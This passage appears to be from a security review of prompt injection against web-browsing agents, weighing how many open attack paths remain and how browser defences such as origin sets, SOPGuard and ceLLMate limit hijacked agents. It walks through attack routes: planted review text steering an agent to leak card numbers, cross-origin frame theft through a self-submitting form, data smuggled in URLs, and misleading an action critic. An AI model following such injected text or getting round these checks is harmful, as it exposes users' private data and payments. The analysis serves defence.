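Villa and Tan don't report how many sites the 94 paths came from, or how the paths divide between Common Crawl and Mind2Web. If they came from, say, 20 sites with about five each, the sample would contain 20 independent findings instead of 94, and the interval would widen to about 57 to 145. Clustering also changes who is exposed. If all 94 were on 20 pages, an agent loading 40 pages at random would have about a 13% chance of encountering one, but someone who used an affected shop every day would encounter one nearly every time.

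Annotation errors could change the total more than sampling error does. If the second model wrongly marked a cue as present in 5% of the 992 paths it cleared, about 50 more paths would be open and the total would be about 144, well above the interval's upper end. Correcting for cues it missed would lower the total. Villa and Tan give no error rate for either annotating model, so it is unclear which kind of error was more common. The count also omits any stranger's text that the first model misclassified as the site's own.

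The second model also had an easier task than Prismata's labeller. It received paths already known to end in untrusted content and looked back for the first sign of it. The labeller follows the same paths without that information, and has to recognise a class name like "ugc-wrap" as a warning when it gets there. It will fail to recognise some cues that are obvious in hindsight, so even a perfect count of missing cues would understate how often it reads untrusted content before deciding on a label.

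A random sample of pages can show how often an agent meets an open path by chance, but Eve chooses where to post. She can look for a busy site with an open path above a useful button, test it with her own account, and leave her text there for every agent that visits. One such site is enough for her, so it makes little difference whether the average across the web is one path per 60 pages or one per 600. The average helps estimate accidental exposure and how much work Eve has to do to find a target, but it doesn't limit what happens after she finds one.

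### Labels that are wrong without any attack

The path count concerns whether a stranger's text can reach the labeller. It doesn't include elements that the labeller gets wrong with nothing hostile in view, and for those the relevant evidence is a separate validation study. Villa and Tan took four page observations from each of five WebArena test sites: GitLab, a map service, a Reddit-style forum, a shop and the shop's administration pages. An expert in web security labelled all 20 by hand, at about an hour each. Six models labelled the same pages, and Villa and Tan compared which elements stayed available to the agent under the expert's labels and under each model's. If $A_{\text{model}}$ and $A_{\text{human}}$ are those two sets, then

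$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A_{\text{model}} \cap A_{\text{human}}|}{|A_{\text{model}}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A_{\text{model}} \cap A_{\text{human}}|}{|A_{\text{human}}|}.$$

A model weakens security when it admits elements the expert would have restricted (low precision), and makes the agent less useful when it restricts elements the agent could safely have had (low recall). All six models had precision above 93%. GPT-5.4-nano was the most cautious, with the highest precision (98.69%) and the lowest recall (82.69%). Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance of precision and recall.

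At these rates, between one and seven of every hundred admitted elements should not have been admitted, if the expert was right. An agent is therefore likely to meet over-permissive labels far more often than open paths, perhaps on most pages. The great majority of these labels are presumably harmless, such as one that admits a footer link the task didn't need. But an average over elements gives the footer link the same weight as the button that changes Alice's delivery address, and Villa and Tan acknowledge that a 95% score leaves room for one mistake on a critical element. Each over-permissive label on a consequential element adds a path to the residual attack surface, and Eve can use that path from anywhere on the page.

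The study is small for the conclusions that depend on it. It used only one expert, so it can't measure how often two experts would disagree, and Villa and Tan mention fatigue and say they don't treat the annotations as ground truth. The pages contained no attacks. The test sites run on well-known software with tidy markup, which probably makes them easier to label than a small shop's hand-built pages. Only the labels from Biba parsing changed between the expert's version and the models', so the study doesn't give a separate error rate for the action gate.

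### How well other methods find the boundary

Other researchers have tested whether a language model can find strangers' content from a page's structure, and their results vary widely. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes a defence that hides such content from the agent. Its experiments mostly rely on site owners to mark the content, but in one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for identifying untrusted regions instead. The researchers first replaced all the text on a page with placeholders that gave only its length, so that no injection could reach the model. They compared the model's rules with hand-made ones on three sites.

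The rules missed 5.8% of element types on Booking.com, none on Reddit and 8.5% on GitLab. These percentages are shares of a total that also includes false alarms. Of the types that were actually untrusted, the model missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. The model found most of the boundaries on Booking.com from a few descriptive tags and the layout, even though most of the site's class names are meaningless strings.

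The scoring was forgiving, however. The researchers grouped elements by tag and class, so a missed type counted as one miss even if it appeared 200 times on the page. They also accepted a match when the model marked the parent or child of the element the human had marked. This is fair when marking either element hides the same text, but if the parent contains other untrusted text, marking only the child leaves that text visible.

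Seip and colleagues tested the same approach on 115 hand-labelled web pages and counted visible items instead of types. It left 44.1% of the untrusted free-text items unmasked with one model and 36.7% with another. Some of the gap from the earlier result probably comes from the wider range of sites and the different models. Seip and colleagues also define untrusted content more broadly, as anything that someone other than the site's operator can cause to change, and they had no reason to tune a rival to their own system. Still, the drop from over 90% of types found to around 60% of items found is a reason not to treat accuracy on three famous sites as typical.

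Their own system instead hides the whole screen by default and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. It missed no free-text items on those pages, but it also hid 56.3% or 76.9% of the trusted items, depending on the model. Both systems propose their rules from placeholders, whereas Prismata's labeller reads the page's real text. The labeller can therefore use a heading like "Customer Reviews", but it can also be exposed to text written by strangers.

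Wrongly trusting a single page element can make an agent vulnerable again. In an appendix, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* reports a test in which the GitLab issue description containing the attacker's text was deliberately marked as trusted. Across attacks with 12 different goals, the success rate rose from 0% to 6%, only slightly below the 8% for an agent whose prompt merely warned it about injections. The rate for an agent with no defence was 17%, so one wrong label removed about a third of the protection. The margins of error are wide, at 5 to 8 points, but the direction is clear.

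Some untrusted content may look like the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, loaded 1,270 live landing pages and recorded which script had created or changed each element. Browsers treat anything a third-party script writes into a page as the site's own content, so they miss 58.7% of third-party elements. That share rises to 90.3% for third-party elements that accept text and 92.2% for those that submit forms. Iqbal argues that Prismata will also treat such content as the site's own unless a cue in the markup shows where it came from. He didn't measure how often that happens, and a model reading class names may well recognise a chat widget that the browser's rule would miss. But Common Crawl's saved HTML, which makes up half of Villa and Tan's sample, largely omits elements that scripts add after the page loads.

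Iqbal's census has the opposite gap. He trusts everything the site's own server and scripts deliver. A shop normally stores its reviews on its own server, so he would count Eve's review as the shop's content.

### What a better census would sample

A better count would load live pages in a browser with their scripts running, and record who wrote each piece of text and which script put it there. It would also include pages behind a login, where an agent finds message boxes, saved payment cards and account settings. Khodayari and colleagues warn that Common Crawl may underrepresent these pages, along with social media feeds.

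Pages should be chosen to reflect what agents actually load. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) studies a different question, but part of its method applies here. It samples pages from Common Crawl's index with known probabilities and weights them by how central each site is in the web's network of links, so obscure pages count less than busy ones. Centrality only approximates what agents load, and logs from real agents would be better. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports such logs for three research agents, and between 16.7% and 23.4% of the addresses they retrieved were user-generated pages. Agents that shop or manage accounts presumably visit a different mix.

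Sampling several pages from each site would show whether an open path comes from one page or from the site's template, and reporting results by site would show how concentrated the exposure is. At least two people should independently label a random part of the sample, including paths that the models had cleared, because an error there would mean missing an attack path. This labelling is less work than it sounds, since 15 to 30 hand-written rules per site covered all the untrusted regions on the three sites in the masking experiment.

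A random sample can't be relied on to include the site Eve would choose. To find it, researchers would need to go through the most heavily used sites one by one and list every open path that leads to a payment, a message or a change of account settings.

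## What standard web security practices change

When Villa and Tan reduce the 94 open paths to 15, they assume that following a link only fetches a page, as it does on a well-built site. An agent's exposure therefore depends partly on how each site handles requests, which the agent's user usually can't see.

### From 94 open paths to 15

Each request a browser sends to a site has a method. GET fetches a page, and POST submits something, such as an order or a new password. RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, classes GET as a safe method, meaning that it is only for reading and should not place an order or alter an account.

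Clicking an ordinary link sends a GET. Of the 94 open paths, 57 lead to plain HTML links and 22 to elements with the accessibility role "link". If no GET changes anything, Eve can't place an order or reset a password by getting Alice's agent to follow a link within the shop. Villa and Tan also set aside links to other sites, because cross-site prompting as they define it stays on one site. The remainder is

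$$94 - (57 + 22) = 15.$$

These 15 paths are buttons, input fields and elements with click handlers. They make up 0.017% of the 90,408 untrusted paths and occur about once every 378 pages. If they were spread evenly, an agent that loads 40 pages in a morning would have about a 10% chance of meeting one, compared with about 50% for the original 94. These estimates are imprecise because the count is so small. Even if the paths occurred independently, the 95% interval for the expected count would run from about 8 to 25, or from roughly one per 670 pages to one per 230.

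### When following a link does harm

Many sites break the rule that safe methods such as GET should not change state. In their 2022 paper *The State of the SameSite*, Khodayari and Pellegrino examined 6,951 state-changing requests on the 1,000 most popular sites and found that 721 (10.3%) used GET. They confirmed that an attacker could exploit 2.6% of these, including some at Mailchimp and Pixiv.

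The 10.3% is the share of state-changing requests that use GET, not the share of links that change something, so it does not imply that about eight of the 79 links are dangerous. The share of links that do is probably much lower, because most links only lead to other pages. The measurement shows that the premise fails on some popular sites, but not how often it fails for links like these.

Eve has a better option on sites that let her post links. A web address can carry parameters, so a link can contain the values that a form would normally submit. Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, tested how often sites accept this substitution. Their crawler visited the 10,000 most popular sites, recorded the POST requests it triggered, and moved each request's contents into the address of a GET. As a control, it also sent a GET with no parameters. They counted a request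 as interchangeable only if the reply to the rewritten GET was equivalent to the reply to the POST and the control's reply was not. They found at least one such request on 407 sites, or 4.1% of all the sites and 14.9% of the 2,734 they could test.

Suppose the shop's delivery-address form accepts GET requests. Eve could post a link containing her own address, and the agent would redirect Alice's parcels by clicking it. Golinelli and colleagues didn't demonstrate anything this serious. Their crawler never logged in and avoided requests that looked likely to change something, and searches were the largest group of interchangeable requests, so the study provides little evidence about whether account settings are vulnerable. Khodayari and Pellegrino's older paper provides more direct evidence. They could exploit 1.5% of sensitive POST requests by switching them to GET, on sites that included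 PayPal and IMDB.

A GET can also leak data without changing anything in Alice's account. Many sites use a cache, which stores copies of files such as stylesheets and gives everyone the same copy. In an attack called web cache deception, Eve writes a link to an address that the site's server treats as a private page but the cache treats as a stylesheet. If Alice's agent followed the link, the cache would store her page and Eve could fetch it from the same address. Golinelli and colleagues triggered this caching on 9 of the 407 sites, but they weren't logged in, so they had no private data to expose.

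The 22 elements with a link role are harder to dismiss than the plain links. The role makes a screen reader announce the element as a link but doesn't give it an address, so a click does whatever the site's script specifies, which may include sending a POST. "Follow this seller" could easily work this way. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite assumption to Villa and Tan, arguing that the harness can't predict what a click will do because the page's scripts and the site's server decide that. Their defence for browser agents, *SPIDES*, therefore treats every click on a site where the user may have an account as potentially consequential.

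Even a safe link changes what the agent reads next. Eve may be able to write only a display name on the page Alice chose, but a link could take the agent to a forum thread where Eve has written much more. Prismata labels the new page too, but Eve can choose a destination that has an open path.

The case for subtracting links to other sites is the weakest. These links fall outside cross-site prompting by definition, but following one can take Alice's agent to a page that Eve fully controls. In their own experiments, Villa and Tan count a click that leads to a malicious website as a successful attack, noting that one-click browser exploits still occur. By the same standard, a planted link to another site belongs in the residual attack surface. Villa and Tan don't report how many of the 79 links lead to other sites. The click alone wouldn't give Eve the card number, since the agent can't edit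 a link's address, but the agent might enter the number on her page.

The size of the residual depends on which clicks count as harmless:

| Clicks treated as harmless | Open paths | Share of untrusted paths | Pages per open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 0.10% | 60 |
| Plain links | 37 | 0.04% | 153 |
| All links | 15 | 0.017% | 378 |

For an unfamiliar site, 94 is the safer figure. The figure of 37 applies only if the site's GET requests neither change nor leak anything and the harness blocks links to other sites. The figure of 15 also requires that the scripts behind the link-like elements only open pages.

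### Practices that keep out hostile scripts

Output sanitising stops Eve from adding her own HTML, though it can't remove an injection written in plain English. On a shop that sanitises reviews, her text stays inside a container that the shop built. Without sanitising, she could add a false heading or a button marked "Continue to checkout", or use styling to hide her instructions from human readers. Prismata relies on sanitising because its labels are only as reliable as the page structure it reads.

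Sites also need to sanitise what language models write. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a prompt led DeepSeek's chatbot to output a script, which the chat page then ran in the user's session. The underlying flaw was in the page, which displayed the output as live HTML. A shop should treat a reply posted by Alice's agent as it would any customer's text, because Eve may have influenced the wording.

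A site sends a Content Security Policy (CSP) with a page to tell the browser which scripts it may run and where it may load other content from. This limits the damage if sanitising fails and a hostile script gets into the page. Prismata's threat model assumes that no hostile script runs on the shop's own origin, and a CSP makes that assumption more likely to hold. A CSP does not filter text, so Eve's review reaches the agent whether or not the shop has one.

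Google's AdSense puts advertisements in sandboxed frames that follow the SafeFrame industry specification. The words inside can still mislead an agent, but the frame reliably shows the harness where outside content begins, so the labeller doesn't have to infer it from a class name. That boundary is missing when sites let an outside company's script write directly into the page, as Iqbal's crawl suggests they often do.

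Sites can also stop other sites from loading their pages in a frame. This protects against clickjacking, in which a hostile page loads the shop in an invisible frame and tricks the visitor into clicking the shop's buttons. If Alice's agent ends up on Eve's website, this restriction keeps the shop's real buttons from appearing there.

### Why anti-forgery measures don't stop the agent

Suppose Alice is logged in to the shop and visits Eve's website. Eve's page can make Alice's browser send a request to the shop, and the browser may attach Alice's login cookie, so the shop treats the request as hers. This is cross-site request forgery, and sites have three main defences against it:

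- **Anti-forgery tokens.** The shop puts an unpredictable value in each of its forms, ties it to Alice's session and rejects submissions without it. Eve's page can't read the value, because the browser's same-origin policy keeps one site's scripts from reading another site's pages.
- **SameSite cookies.** The browser withholds the login cookie from requests that start on another site. The Lax setting makes an exception when the user navigates by GET, for example by clicking a link. The Strict setting makes no such exception.
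- **Fetch Metadata.** The browser adds headers that tell the server whether a request came from the same site and what kind of request it is, and the server can reject requests that don't fit.

All three check either where a request came from or whether the sender has seen the shop's own form. A hijacked agent passes both checks because it opens the form in Alice's browser, which receives a valid token with it. When the agent clicks the button, the browser sends the token and Alice's cookie, along with headers that correctly identify the shop's own page as the source. The shop receives the same request Alice would have sent, so it can't tell from the request that she didn't want it.

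A link that Eve posts on the shop also avoids most of these checks. The request starts on the shop's own page, so the browser includes even a Strict cookie, and a Fetch Metadata policy against cross-site requests does not reject it. A token could help if the server checked for one on GET requests, but web frameworks typically exempt GET on the assumption that it is safe. Golinelli and colleagues tested 115 interchangeable requests that appeared to carry tokens. In seven cases, on two sites, the server rejected a POST with a missing or altered token but accepted the equivalent GET. In another 78, the server accepted invalid tokens with either method. Some of those values may not have been anti-forgery tokens, since the researchers identified them by names such as "state".

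These defences are more useful if the agent follows a link to Eve's website while the browser still holds Alice's logins. Forged requests from Eve's page are cross-site, so the shop and the browser can block them as they would if Alice had visited the page herself. The remaining gap is GET requests that change state, which Lax cookies allow. *Fetch Me If You Can* (Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues, 2026), a study of Fetch Metadata, leaves such requests out of its formal analysis by assuming that sites follow HTTP's rules, much as Villa and Tan do.

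Anti-forgery checks can also protect an agent's own stored data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian construct a scenario in which a forged request writes false information into an assistant's memory, and the model reads it during a later task. An anti-forgery token would stop this attack because the attacker's page, which sends the request, doesn't have one.

### Asking for the password again

Many sites ask for a password or one-time code before a sensitive step, even if the user is already logged in. This protects against someone who gains access to an open session, for example on an unattended computer. Similarly, a hijacked agent has the user's session but may not have their password. One attack in the WASP benchmark tries to make the agent change the user's email address through the site's ordinary account settings. A password prompt could stop that attack even if the injection had misled the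 model.

A password prompt offers less protection if the harness can provide the password. Some systems give the agent login details for its tasks, and a password manager may fill in the field automatically. A code sent to Alice's phone is harder to obtain, but a code sent by email offers little protection from an agent that can read her inbox. Sites also reserve these prompts for a few actions. Hardly any would ask for a password before posting a reply to a review, and if the agent already has the card number, Eve only needs it to post the number in such a reply.

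### Markup that announces a stranger's text

Descriptive markup supplies the structural cues that Prismata's labeller uses, so it is the only established practice here that can close the uncued paths themselves. Web developers add it for other reasons, mainly to help people who use screen readers navigate a page.

Villa and Tan expect such cues to be common because designers put headings above the content they describe, modern development methods give containers descriptive names, and search engines reward clear structure. They also say that accessibility standards such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require section headings. This is less convincing, since the guidelines' specific criterion on section headings belongs to their strictest level, AAA, which most sites don't aim for. Villa and Tan's own census is better evidence, since all but 94 of the actionable paths had a cue.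 Site owners could probably close many of those 94 paths by adding one clearly named container to each.

Section names usually describe the kind of content rather than its author, so they don't reliably show whether to trust it. A section called "Product details" might contain text from the shop or from an outside seller. The names also do little to protect an agent unless a defence uses them, because the agent's model can read the heading "Customer reviews" and still obey an instruction in the review below it.

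### How many sites follow these practices

The available figures measure different things on different sets of sites. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey covers Content Security Policy (CSP). Bernardo and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites in the summer of 2025, and Khodayari and Pellegrino tracked SameSite cookie settings on the top 500,000 sites until March 2021.

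| Practice | Sites that use it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| X-Frame-Options, an older limit on framing | 51.3% | Bernardo and colleagues |
| Any Content Security Policy | 21.9% | HTTP Archive |
| An explicit SameSite setting | 18.9% | Khodayari and Pellegrino |
| A framing limit within a CSP | 15.1% | Bernardo and colleagues |
| A Fetch Metadata policy | 0.23% | Bernardo and colleagues |

The CSP figure overstates protection against scripts. Sites mostly use their policies to require encrypted connections or limit framing. Among sites whose policies use the keywords that control scripts, 92% include the one that permits scripts written directly into the page, although browsers ignore that permission in some stricter policies. *ten years of web security* (2026), by Report URI, a company that sells monitoring for these policies, reports that keyword in 46.8% of all policies, including those that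 don't restrict scripts. It also reports that 24.7% of policies use a nonce, a random value that identifies approved scripts. If that share held for HTTP Archive's sites, only about 5% of all sites would have a policy with a nonce.

The SameSite figure, by contrast, understates protection, because Chrome has treated cookies with no setting as Lax by default since July 2020. Chrome did make a temporary exception for new cookies, which it still sent with cross-site POST requests for two minutes after they were set. Some sites also opt out. According to HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025), 11% of first-party cookies on desktop use `SameSite=None`, which allows them to be sent with all cross-site requests.

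The reduction from 94 to 15 depends on sites keeping GET requests safe, and none of these figures measures how many do. The headers in the table don't determine how a site handles GET, so a site with all of them could still delete an account when someone follows a link. The closest evidence is that 10.3% of state-changing requests on popular sites used GET and 14.9% of testable sites had an interchangeable request, but neither figure gives the share of sites where every link is safe.

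Sites that adopt one of these defences seem more likely to adopt others. Bernardo and colleagues found X-Frame-Options on 88.6% of the sites with a Fetch Metadata policy, compared with 51.3% of sites overall. Fetch Metadata policies were also more common on the most popular sites. Of the top 1,000, 2.8% had one, and nearly all of the sites that did belonged to Google or Meta. An agent that visits only a few large services may therefore benefit from several of these defences at once, while one that shops around small retailers may have very few.

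### What site owners could add for agents

These older practices mostly control which code and requests the browser accepts. An agent also needs to know who wrote each part of a page, and the site's operator is best placed to provide that information. In SPIDES, operators label content in the HTML as trusted or untrusted, and the harness hides untrusted content from the acting model. A hostile site could label its own text as trusted, so SPIDES ignores labels from any site that the user hasn't listed as trustworthy. Honest mistakes are a bigger concern, because unlabelled content on a listed site counts as trusted. If the shop forgot to label its reviews, Eve's text would reach the agent as though the shop had written it.

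Such labels are still at the research stage. Zverev and colleagues evaluated theirs on 28 interlinked websites they built themselves, so the results don't show how accurately ordinary developers would label a large, changing site. With ceLLMate, operators instead supply a map showing what each type of network request does.

WebMCP is a proposal to let sites declare tools for agents. A page could offer an "add to basket" function with fields for the product and quantity, so the agent wouldn't need to work out what a button does. An action gate could then check the function and its inputs without interpreting the surrounding page, which would remove much of the web entanglement problem for declared actions. WebMCP is a draft from a community group at the W3C, a web standards body, so it isn't a formal standard and browsers don't have to support it.

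Declared tools would leave some attack paths open. A function that fetches reviews would still return Eve's text, and one that posts a reply could still send her Alice's card details. The site's ordinary buttons would also remain on the page, so the harness would have to disable them or keep gating them.

Labels and declared tools require work from every site that adopts them, and the history of CSP suggests that adoption could be slow. A 2014 study cited by Bernardo and colleagues found that only 815 of the million most popular sites enforced a policy. Eleven years later, HTTP Archive found a policy on about a fifth of the sites it crawled.

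## Limits on which sites and requests an agent may reach

The developer of Alice's browser can limit which sites her agent reads, where it types and which requests it sends, even though Alice can't make every shop label its reviews or keep its GET requests safe. Among the main designs, Chrome limits the agent to certain sites, SOPGuard tracks data from one site to another, and ceLLMate checks each network request.

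### A boundary built for scripts

Browsers separate sites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Since 1995, the same-origin policy has stopped scripts on one origin from reading pages or stored data that belong to another. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, formalise it, a script on page $w_k$ may read data from page $w_s$ only if

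$$o(w_k) = o(w_s), \qquad o(w) = \big(\text{scheme}(w),\ \text{host}(w),\ \text{port}(w)\big).$$

Two web addresses have the same origin only if their scheme (such as HTTP or HTTPS), host and port all match. A shop's encrypted pages therefore have a different origin from its unencrypted ones, and an address with "www" in front has a different origin from the same address without it.

The same-origin policy lets Alice keep her bank open in one tab and Eve's website in another. It doesn't stop Alice from copying her balance into a form on Eve's site, since a person who does that by hand presumably means to. An agent can do the same copying automatically by reading the bank's page, keeping the text in its record of the task and typing it into Eve's site. The browser doesn't block this because no script on one site has accessed the other. The protection between the two sites is then only as strong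 as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

### Seven browsers tested in early 2026

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven products handle the boundary between origins. They used pages that each stated a different fact about one person's favourite animals. One page mentioned cats and embedded a frame from another domain that mentioned horses. If an agent reading that page answered that the person liked horses, it had read across origins. One success counted as a yes, and they repeated failed attempts at least three times in fresh chats before recording a no.

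| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
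| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four products that can read frames from other origins can also type, and a theft requires both abilities. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots, and Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, could run scripts in any page or frame. A "no" in the table is weaker evidence than a "yes" because the tests often couldn't show whether code blocked the action or the model declined it.

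Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole content from an embedded frame using Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page instructed the agent to include the frame's content in a summary and enter the summary into a form that submitted itself. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking content from the surrounding page. The reverse attack is probably more dangerous, because sites with private data often block other sites from embedding them, while almost any page may embed an advertisement.

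The testers found no working injection for Chrome, Claude for Chrome or Comet, although they didn't try to develop a sophisticated one. Their settings favoured the attacker, because Atlas could use the testers' logins and Claude for Chrome could follow its plans without asking for approval each time.

All the vendors received the findings more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. Perplexity hadn't answered by publication, but according to a later University of Washington article, it also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox never responded. OpenAI's reason isn't relevant to the study, which examines what an attacker gains once an injection succeeds, and OpenAI itself expects some injections to succeed.

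The study recommends isolating agents by origin and recording where their information came from. The security firm Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion shortly before. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft and session confusion in unnamed browsers, and mainly advises developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

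### Chrome's layers

Google had already published a similar design. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several defences around the Gemini model that reads web pages to plan each action.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and can veto any that doesn't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so Eve's review can't reach the critic directly. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and repeated failures can return control to the user.

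For each task, Chrome also restricts the agent to two sets of origins, one it may only read from and one it may both read from and act on. A gating function that never receives untrusted web content decides which origins the task needs. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome leaves the frame out of the model's input.

The benefit is easiest to see by counting routes. Let $R$ be the origins the agent may read and $W$ the ones among them where it may also act. A hijacked agent can carry data from any origin in $R$ to any other origin in $W$, which gives

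$$|W|\,\big(|R| - 1\big)$$

cross-origin routes. Suppose Alice's task needs her webmail, a shop and a forum. If the agent may act on all three, there are six routes, and making the webmail read-only leaves four. An unrestricted agent in a browser logged in to 20 sites would have 380.

Chrome also restricts the web addresses that the model writes itself, because a hijacked agent could leak Alice's card number by putting it in one. Ordinary code allows the model to write only known, public addresses, so it would block a newly invented one containing the number.

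An injection classifier examines each page while the planning model works, and blocks actions based on content it judges hostile. Parker gives no error rates for it. Wang and colleagues tested five other detectors on hostile and clean pages and found none that was reliable on both. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the type of site. DataSentinel missed every attack on pages resembling X or Discord, though it flagged no clean pages of that kind.

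Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password. The agent also "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential steps. This is a weaker commitment because a classifier must first recognise such a step.

Chrome launched with only part of the design. Parker says the first version tracked only the set of origins where the agent may act, and he gives no date for the rest. He doesn't explain how that version treats a site the task only needs to read. Either Chrome adds the site to the set, which also lets the agent act there, or the agent can read the site without the origin check.

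In the Washington tests, about two months later, Chrome with Gemini still read frames from another origin. The full design would hide such frames if they were unrelated to the task. But the testers had asked about the page's contents, so the gate may have treated the frame as relevant. Answering a question about an open page may also involve fewer checks than an agentic task. The result is consistent with the simpler version still being in use, but doesn't establish it.

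The critic is limited because it judges actions proposed by a model that has read Eve's review, and further work on the origin sets won't change that. If the metadata leaves out the text the agent is about to type, the critic can't detect a card number in a reply. If the metadata includes that text, Eve might get the planning model to write something that misleads the critic. Parker says only that the web can't poison the critic "directly", which doesn't rule out this indirect route.

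### Following data from one origin to another

Chrome's origin sets say where data may go but don't record where a given sentence came from. SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, adds such a record. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin as a label. When the model derives something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard gives it the labels of everything that went into it:

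$$O_r = \bigcup_{j \in J_r} O_j$$

Here $J_r$ is the set of stored items used to produce the new text $r$. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the action and asks the user, who can approve the transfer if they intended it.

Working out $J_r$ is the hard part. Giving new text the label of every site visited so far would be safe but would cause constant false alarms. SOPGuard instead prompts the agent's own model to list the items it used. Researchers scored the predicted labels against the correct ones by dividing the number of labels in both sets by the number in either. Across tasks with data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match.

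SOPBench tests whether an injection can make an agent copy private data from one page to another. It pairs ten categories of page that hold private data, such as banking and email, with five categories where a leak would matter, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent first does an ordinary task with the private data, then visits a second page that contains an injected request for that data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the requested data into the second page.

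Unprotected browsers often leaked the data. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 did so in 3% to 42% of runs on the Reddit-style pages, depending on the source, and in 81% to 100% on Google Forms. When another model had repeatedly refined the injections, the range on the Reddit-style pages rose to 31% to 73%. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, including 29 of the 30 on Google Forms. Google Forms may be especially effective for these attacks because the attacker controls the whole page and forms are a normal place for an agent to enter personal details.

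Wang and colleagues also report leaks without an attacker. When they embedded a private page in another site and asked BrowserOS to summarise everything and enter the summary into that site, it copied private data in every run. This setup is artificial, since sites with private data often refuse to be embedded in a frame, and a request to summarise the whole page arguably covers the frame. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages in turn and neither contained an injection.

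With SOPGuard, the violation rate fell to zero in every setting. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks didn't measurably change. A transfer no longer counts as a violation once the user approves it, so the zero rate shows that SOPGuard detected the transfers, but not that users will refuse every leak.

An attacker can also try to deceive the model that works out the labels. Wang and colleagues wrote injections telling it to treat the text as coming only from the current page. Hand-written injections had almost no effect, while optimised ones raised the violation rate slightly and needed many more attempts. These results, from 100 sampled cases, are encouraging, but they accept that better attacks may exist.

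### Checking requests instead of clicks

A list of permitted sites doesn't limit what the agent may do on them. Meng and colleagues try to limit those actions with ceLLMate, which checks the requests that the browser sends to a site. A POST to a shop's order address places an order however the agent triggered it. In an early experiment, they blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but it reached the site by searching for it and clicking the result.

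The site's operator supplies an "agent sitemap" that translates requests into named actions such as `ViewCart` or `PlaceOrder`. The operator or another trusted party writes policies that allow or deny these actions, sometimes with a condition. When Alice gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the narrowest suitable policies, based only on her request and the policy descriptions. Alice confirms them, and they stay fixed until she changes them.

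For the bow tie, the policy might allow the agent to view the cart and place one order of up to $50. Without the limit of one, the agent could place two orders of $49 and stay within the policy. The policy wouldn't allow the agent to post a reply to a review, so ceLLMate should block Eve's original attack even though the shop is a permitted site.

Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate blocks the injection attacks in the WASP benchmark and adds 7.25% to 15% to the running time. The models chose the right policies more than 94% of the time. The WASP result depends on a suitable sitemap, and Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for GitLab, covering 51 project functions. Where a sitemap is wrong or leaves out an action, ceLLMate adds no protection.

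Vague requests are also a problem. "Purchase a coffee maker" doesn't name a shop, so ceLLMate refuses all access until the user is more specific. This fails safely, but users lose the convenience of having the agent find a shop.

### What an attacker can do within the limits

A hijacked agent can still do anything the limits permit. In the table, each design is assumed to work as described and to be the only defence.

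| What the hijacked agent tries to do | Chrome's origin sets | SOPGuard | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy card details from the shop's account page into a review reply | Open | Open | Closed unless the task allows replies |
| Copy an email into a forum post when the task needs both sites | Open | Asks the user | Open if the task allows posts |
| Type a card number from Alice's own request into a reply | Open | Open | Closed unless the task allows replies |
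| Type private data into a site unrelated to the task | Closed | Asks the user | Closed |

In the first row, the card details never leave the shop's origin. Alice's account page is private and a review reply is public, but the same-origin policy doesn't distinguish between them because they share an origin. A leak from private Reddit messages to a public Reddit comment also stays within one origin. All the attacks in SOPBench move data between origins, so its zero violation rate doesn't measure leaks within a single origin.

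SOPGuard misses the third case because its labels come from pages the agent has read. If Alice includes her card number in her request, the number has no origin label, so SOPGuard detects no conflict when the agent types it into a page. Labelling the user's own data could fix this, but Alice would then have to give approval whenever the agent entered her address at a checkout, unless SOPGuard could determine which sites she meant to have it.

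The check also covers only what Wang and colleagues call write tools, and their examples are tools that enter text into a page. If opening an address doesn't count as a write, the agent could leak data by putting it in the address. Chrome's check on addresses would cover that route, so the two designs complement each other.

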